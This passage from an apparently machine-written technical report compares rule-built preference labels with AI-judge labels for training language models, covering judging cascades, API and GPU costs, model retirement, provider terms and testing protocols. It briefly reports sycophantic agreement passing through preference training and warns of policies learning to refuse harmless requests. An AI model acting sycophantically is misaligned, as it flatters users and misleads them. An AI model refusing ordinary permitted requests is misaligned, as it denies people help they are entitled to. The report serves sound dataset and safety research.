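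Traits that a larger model passes on are harder to dilute. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* found that preference training more than doubled the 7B Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users, and that the increase persisted through later reinforcement learning. Training on only the judged pairs produced less sycophantic agreement than training on only the size-rule pairs. The judge may have rejected some of the responses that carry the trait, or the wider range of generators may have made the trait less consistent.

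Both sources favoured longer responses, so the Olmo developers applied a fixed rule to the chat and multi-turn data, keeping only pairs whose responses differed by no more than 100 tokens. This lowered some scores, especially in mathematics, but in informal tests the team almost always preferred the shorter answers. With this filter, the 7B model was also stronger after the final stage of reinforcement learning.

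### Sending only doubtful pairs to a strong judge

The judge in the Capital One experiment had to read every pair. A cheaper arrangement is to let a small model check all the constructed labels and to pay for a strong judge only when the small model disagrees:

1. Construct the pairs and label them by prompt or by size.
2. Have a cheap model, such as a small reward model, compare the two responses in each pair.
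3. Keep the constructed label if the cheap model agrees with it.
4. Otherwise, send the pair to the strong judge and use its label.

In the noise model, this could greatly reduce the number of pairs the strong judge has to label. Suppose that $d = 1.5s$, the cheap judge has $e = s$ and the strong judge has $e = s/2$. The cheap judge disagrees with about 23 of every 100 constructed labels. On those pairs, the constructed label is right only 57% of the time, while the strong judge is right 82% of the time. If the strong judge relabels only those pairs, overall accuracy is about 91%, the same as if it had labelled all 100.

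The disputed pairs are harder than average, so the strong judge does worse on them than its usual 91%. A developer with many more pairs than training needs could discard the disputed ones, as Kim and colleagues did. Paying for a strong judge makes more sense when prompts are scarce, or when the disputed pairs cover a subject that the rest of the dataset does not.

DLMA's score could replace the cheap judge when one model wrote both responses, since GPT-4 is less likely to agree with the labels of low-scoring pairs. Size-rule pairs need a check from a model that can judge other models' text.

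The calculation assumes that the two judges' errors are independent of each other and of how the labels were constructed. If the larger generator writes longer answers and the cheap judge favors them, it will approve many of the wrong labels, and those pairs will never reach the strong judge. To measure how often this happens, a developer can also send the strong judge a random sample of the pairs the cheap judge approved, and have people label part of that sample in case the strong judge has the same bias.

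## Cost, access and the choice for a laboratory without a frontier model

Sending only the doubtful pairs to a strong judge saves money, but this matters only if labelling is expensive, as it was in 2023. By late 2026 a laboratory could label a whole dataset through an API for less than $100, so the choice now depends more on accuracy, how long the judge stays available and what its provider allows.

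### Tokens per pair

Both routes start by generating two responses to each prompt, so the difference in cost is the judge's work. The judge usually makes two passes, reading its instructions, the prompt and both responses each time, and it may write out its reasoning. For $N$ pairs, it reads and writes

$$T_{\text{in}} = N\,k\,(I + P + 2R), \qquad T_{\text{out}} = N\,k\,C$$

tokens, where $k$ is the number of passes, and $I$, $P$, $R$ and $C$ are the lengths of the instructions, the prompt, one response and the reasoning. The verdict itself adds only a token or so per pass.

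An AI judge labeling 265,000 pairs, about the size of Geng and colleagues' best dataset, would process about 610 million input tokens. This assumes two passes per pair, each with 150 tokens of instructions, a 200-token prompt and two 400-token responses, for a total of 2,300 tokens per pair. If the judge also writes 300 tokens of reasoning per pass, that adds about 160 million output tokens.

The two-step reasoning procedure of Lee and colleagues costs more than this because its second call repeats the whole prompt with the reasoning added, which raises the input in the example to about 1.4 billion tokens. Asking for the reasoning and the verdict in a single call avoids the repetition.

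Judging can take far more computation than generating the responses. A model with $n$ parameters performs roughly $2n$ arithmetic operations per token. By that estimate, a 70B judge making two passes without reasoning needs about 60 times as many operations per pair as Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B need to write the two responses. An 8B judge needs about seven times as many as the two Qwen models.

### API prices

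The table calculates the example's cost at OpenAI's September 2026 batch rates, which are half its standard rates. GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's most capable model, and Sol and Luna are cheaper models of the same generation. The rate for GPT-4o, the judge used for the Tülu 3 data, comes from OpenAI's *Pricing*.

| Judge | Reading the pairs | Writing 300 tokens of reasoning per pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
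| GPT-6 Astra | $3,048 | $3,975 | $7,023 |
| GPT-4o | $762 | $795 | $1,557 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $610 | $795 | $1,405 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $30 | $40 | $70 |

Reasoning length is the least certain part of the estimate. Each extra 1,000 tokens per pass would add about $130 to the Luna bill and $13,000 to the Astra bill. Developers cannot switch off reasoning in Astra, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, so a laboratory should run a trial on a few hundred pairs before setting a budget.

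Geng and colleagues put the cost of the GPT-4o annotation of the Tülu 3 data at about $10,000 for 271,000 prompts, or 3.7 cents per prompt. The example pair costs 1.2 cents at GPT-4o's standard rates. The original annotation probably cost more because GPT-4o scored a larger pool of responses for each prompt. Luna's rates are 20 to 25 times lower than GPT-4o's, so the same number of tokens would now cost about $400 to $500, or half that in batch mode, though Luna may not judge as well as GPT-4o.

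Geng and colleagues also estimate that their 3B recipe used about 6% of the original compute to generate its data. That saving comes from using small generators and does not depend on removing the judge. A laboratory could generate responses with the same small models and still spend $70 to label them with Luna.

Human labels are still the most expensive option, by much more than the tenfold difference that Lee and colleagues estimated. At $1 per label, the bottom of Lambert's range for 2026, human labels for the example would cost $265,000, which is 38 times the Astra bill. A laboratory therefore gains most by using its human labels to check the cheaper labellers, which takes only a few hundred labels.

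### Running a downloadable judge

A laboratory that runs its own judge pays for GPU time instead of tokens. Suppose one data-centre GPU sustains 300 trillion operations per second while processing input text, and a 70B judge generates 1,000 tokens per second per GPU. Actual speeds vary a great deal with the hardware and software.

| Judge | Tokens read per pair | GPU-hours for 265,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
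| 8B reward model | 1,200 | 5 |
| 8B prompted judge, no reasoning | 2,300 | 9 |
| 70B prompted judge, no reasoning | 2,300 | 79 |
| 70B prompted judge, 300 tokens of reasoning | 2,300 | 123 |

The reward model processes less text because it needs no instructions and no second pass. At an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour, labeling the dataset would cost about $14 with the reward model and about $370 with the 70B judge with reasoning. At these speeds, the 70B judge is cheaper than GPT-6 Sol in batch mode if a GPU-hour costs less than about $11, but cheaper than Luna only if it costs less than 57 cents. These figures exclude staff time for setting up the judge.

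The minimum hardware depends on how much memory the model needs. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of an 8B model take up 16 GB and those of a 70B model 140 GB, and each request needs additional working memory. The small model fits on a single GPU, while the large one needs at least two 80 GB GPUs, or one if the laboratory compresses the weights to 8 bits and keeps the batches small.

The earlier results for 8B reward models and Llama 3.3 70B make downloadable judges worth testing. Those judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer downloadable models may judge better. A laboratory can check this with the test described below, since a high score for general ability does not establish it.

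### Retired models and missing probabilities

A provider can retire an API judge before a project ends. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4.1 and two versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. After that date, other researchers will not be able to use the standard API to repeat the judging behind the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 preference data, although OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity for a retired model.

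The notice period was three months. OpenAI promises at least six for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require less, so a laboratory should not plan a long project around the promised minimum. The recommended replacement for both models is GPT-6 Luna. A new judge may have different biases, and mixing its labels with the old judge's could give the data a pattern unrelated to quality. At Luna's price, relabelling everything is usually safer than mixing labels.

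Retiring an AI judge affects a finished dataset less than a method that needs the judge throughout training, such as direct RLAIF. A laboratory using such a method cannot rerun the training at all once the judge is unavailable. Saving the weights of a downloadable judge, with its instructions and software versions, avoids this problem.

Newer API models may also return less information. OpenAI does not provide token probabilities for GPT-6 Astra or let developers set its temperature, which controls how random its output is. Soft labels are made from token probabilities, so Astra cannot supply them directly. A developer can estimate them by counting verdicts over repeated calls, but ten calls cost ten times as much as one and still give only a coarse estimate. With one verdict for each order of the two responses, the average can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. A developer who uses a downloadable judge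 can read all of its probabilities.

### What providers' terms allow

Some providers' terms restrict using their models as judges, regardless of price. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025, which covers businesses and API customers, assigns ownership of the output to the customer. That output includes a judge's verdict, even if it is a single letter, and the agreement forbids using it to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services.

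The agreement makes an exception for models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", provided that the customer does not distribute or sell them. A reward model that stays inside the laboratory might qualify. A general chatbot trained with that reward model is harder to fit under the exception. With DPO, the labels train the chatbot directly, so there is no intermediate classifier that might qualify. The agreement does not define "compete", so it is less clear whether it permits a narrow in-house tool.

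OpenAI can suspend a customer who breaks these terms. The agreement usually excludes indirect damages, such as lost profits, but not for breaches of this group of restrictions. A separate cap on total liability still applies. OpenAI's terms for individuals, in force since January 2026, contain a similar ban, so using a personal account does not avoid it.

Anthropic's terms for schools forbid customers to use its services "to train competing AI models" without its express approval. ConductAtlas, which archives online terms, recorded the same clause in Anthropic's Commercial Terms. The clause covers access to the service for that purpose, so it seems to apply whether the competing model learns from whole responses or only from labels. Both companies' restrictions could also affect the use of an API model as an evaluator during development.

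Constructed labels avoid these restrictions only if the responses also come from models whose terms permit the use. If an API model writes the chosen responses, its output is in the training data even without a judge. Downloadable models have their own licences, which may limit commercial use or set conditions on models trained with their output. A laboratory should check the terms for every generator and judge, keep a copy of the version it relied on, and ask for written permission where the wording is unclear.

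### Testing both labellers

A laboratory can compare the two kinds of label on its own prompts before building the full dataset:

1. Describe the quality that training should improve, and draw prompts from the intended use.
2. Construct about 1,500 pairs, and run each candidate judge on them.
3. Have people label 300 of these pairs at random. Hide where the responses came from and shuffle their order.
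4. Have people label more of the pairs on which the judge and the constructed label disagree.
5. Train a small policy on each set of labels, using the same response pairs.
6. Compare the policies directly, with a correction for length.

The standard error of a measured accuracy $A$ on $n$ pairs is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

With 300 pairs and an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about five points either way. Splitting the sample into three kinds of prompt, with 100 pairs each, raises the standard error to 4.3 points. That is enough data to detect a judge that fails badly on mathematics, but not to rank two similar judges on each kind of prompt.

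When the labellers agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only the disputed pairs affect the difference between their accuracies. If the judge alone is right on $b$ pairs and the constructed label alone is right on $c$, the difference and its approximate standard error are

$$\hat{A}_{\text{judge}} - \hat{A}_{\text{construction}} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

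Suppose the judge and the size rule disagree on 58 of 300 pairs, which is about the rate at which GPT-4o disagreed with the rule, and people side with the judge on 35 of them. The judge is four points more accurate, but the standard error is 2.5 points, so the difference is too uncertain to settle the choice between them.

Labelling only disputed pairs makes the comparison much more precise. At the same rate of disagreement, 1,540 constructed pairs yield about 300 disputed ones, and human labels on those reduce the standard error of the difference to about 1.1 points. The random sample is still necessary, because errors that both labellers make never appear among the disputed pairs. People also make random errors, which make the difference look smaller than it is, so two people should label each disputed pair if the budget allows.

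Training a policy tests things that label accuracy cannot measure, such as whether the policy has learned an accidental marker. One pass of DPO over 30,000 pairs takes about two GPU-hours for an 8B policy on the GPU assumed above, or somewhat more in practice. That is short enough for a laboratory to do at least two runs with different random seeds for each set of labels. It should also train one policy on the same pairs with random labels. If that policy improves as much as the others, the gain comes from something other than the labels. This is a real possibility, given the Capital One results on reversed labels.

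The evaluator should be neither the judge that supplied the labels nor a close relative of it, since it could reward the biases it passed on. To correct for length, a developer can fit the model

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma(a + b\,\delta)$$

to the results of the comparisons, where $\delta$ is the logarithm of the length of A's response divided by the length of B's. At equal lengths $\delta$ is zero, so $\sigma(a)$ is the corrected win rate. If $a$ is 0.12, policy A wins 53% of the time at equal lengths, even if its raw win rate is 60%. The correction can remove real quality when a longer answer contains more useful information, so both figures are worth reporting.

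If the corrected results differ by no more than the variation between seeds, the constructed labels are the better choice, because they do not depend on a judge remaining available or on its provider's permission. If the policy trained on the judge's labels performs clearly better, the cost of labelling is seldom a reason to reject it.

### A trait that prompts can produce

If the laboratory wants its model to explain medical letters in plain language, contrasting prompts are the natural first choice, because any competent generator can write both a plain version and a jargon-heavy one on request. The resulting labels are probably very accurate already, and a small prompted judge may not improve on them.

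The greater danger is that the plain versions are also shorter or leave out important details. Accuracy on the constructed pairs will not reveal this, since the plain version is still the plainer of the two. The laboratory should also have people label 300 pairs of ordinary responses to the unmodified prompt and test the trained reward model on them. A policy trained with DPO has no separate reward model, but the laboratory can score each response with $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ instead. If the scores agree with people's labels no more often than a rule that always picks the shorter response, the laboratory should revise the prompts so that both versions have the same length and content.

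### General helpfulness

The size rule is a better starting point for labelling helpfulness, because no short prompt describes everything that makes an answer helpful. But published results vary a lot with the choice of generators, so a laboratory that relies on a single pair risks choosing a poor one.

A safer plan would be to take responses from several downloadable models, the better ones about as strong as the policy, and compare three datasets: size-rule pairs, the same pairs relabelled by a downloadable judge, and a dataset made up half of size-rule pairs and half of pairs the judge selected from a varied pool. Comparing the first two isolates the effect of the labels. The third resembles Olmo 3's mixture.

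If prompts are scarce, as they may be in a specialist field, the laboratory has more reason to use the best judge it can and to have people label the pairs on which the judge and the size rule disagree.

### A safety property on which larger models are not better

The size rule can be systematically wrong about resistance to jailbreaks, so the laboratory should first run a safety benchmark on both generators and reject the pair if the larger model does worse.

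Geng and colleagues found with their Llama pairs that passing that check is not enough. The prompts also have to include jailbreaks, so that the responses differ in the property that training should improve.

A judge is the better labeller in this case, provided it is instructed to check specifically whether the response gives the harmful help the user requested. The policy should write both responses, as in the safest set-up in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The dataset also needs harmless requests that sound dangerous, with helpful answers labelled as better than refusals, or the policy may learn to refuse them along with the harmful ones.

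The hand-labelled sample should be larger here, because a rare error can matter more than the average. If people find no errors in 300 of the judge's labels, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. In a set of 50,000 safety pairs, that would leave up to 500 harmful answers labelled as better. The final comparison should measure how often jailbreaks absent from the training data succeed and how often the policy refuses ordinary requests, since a win rate on general prompts would miss both.
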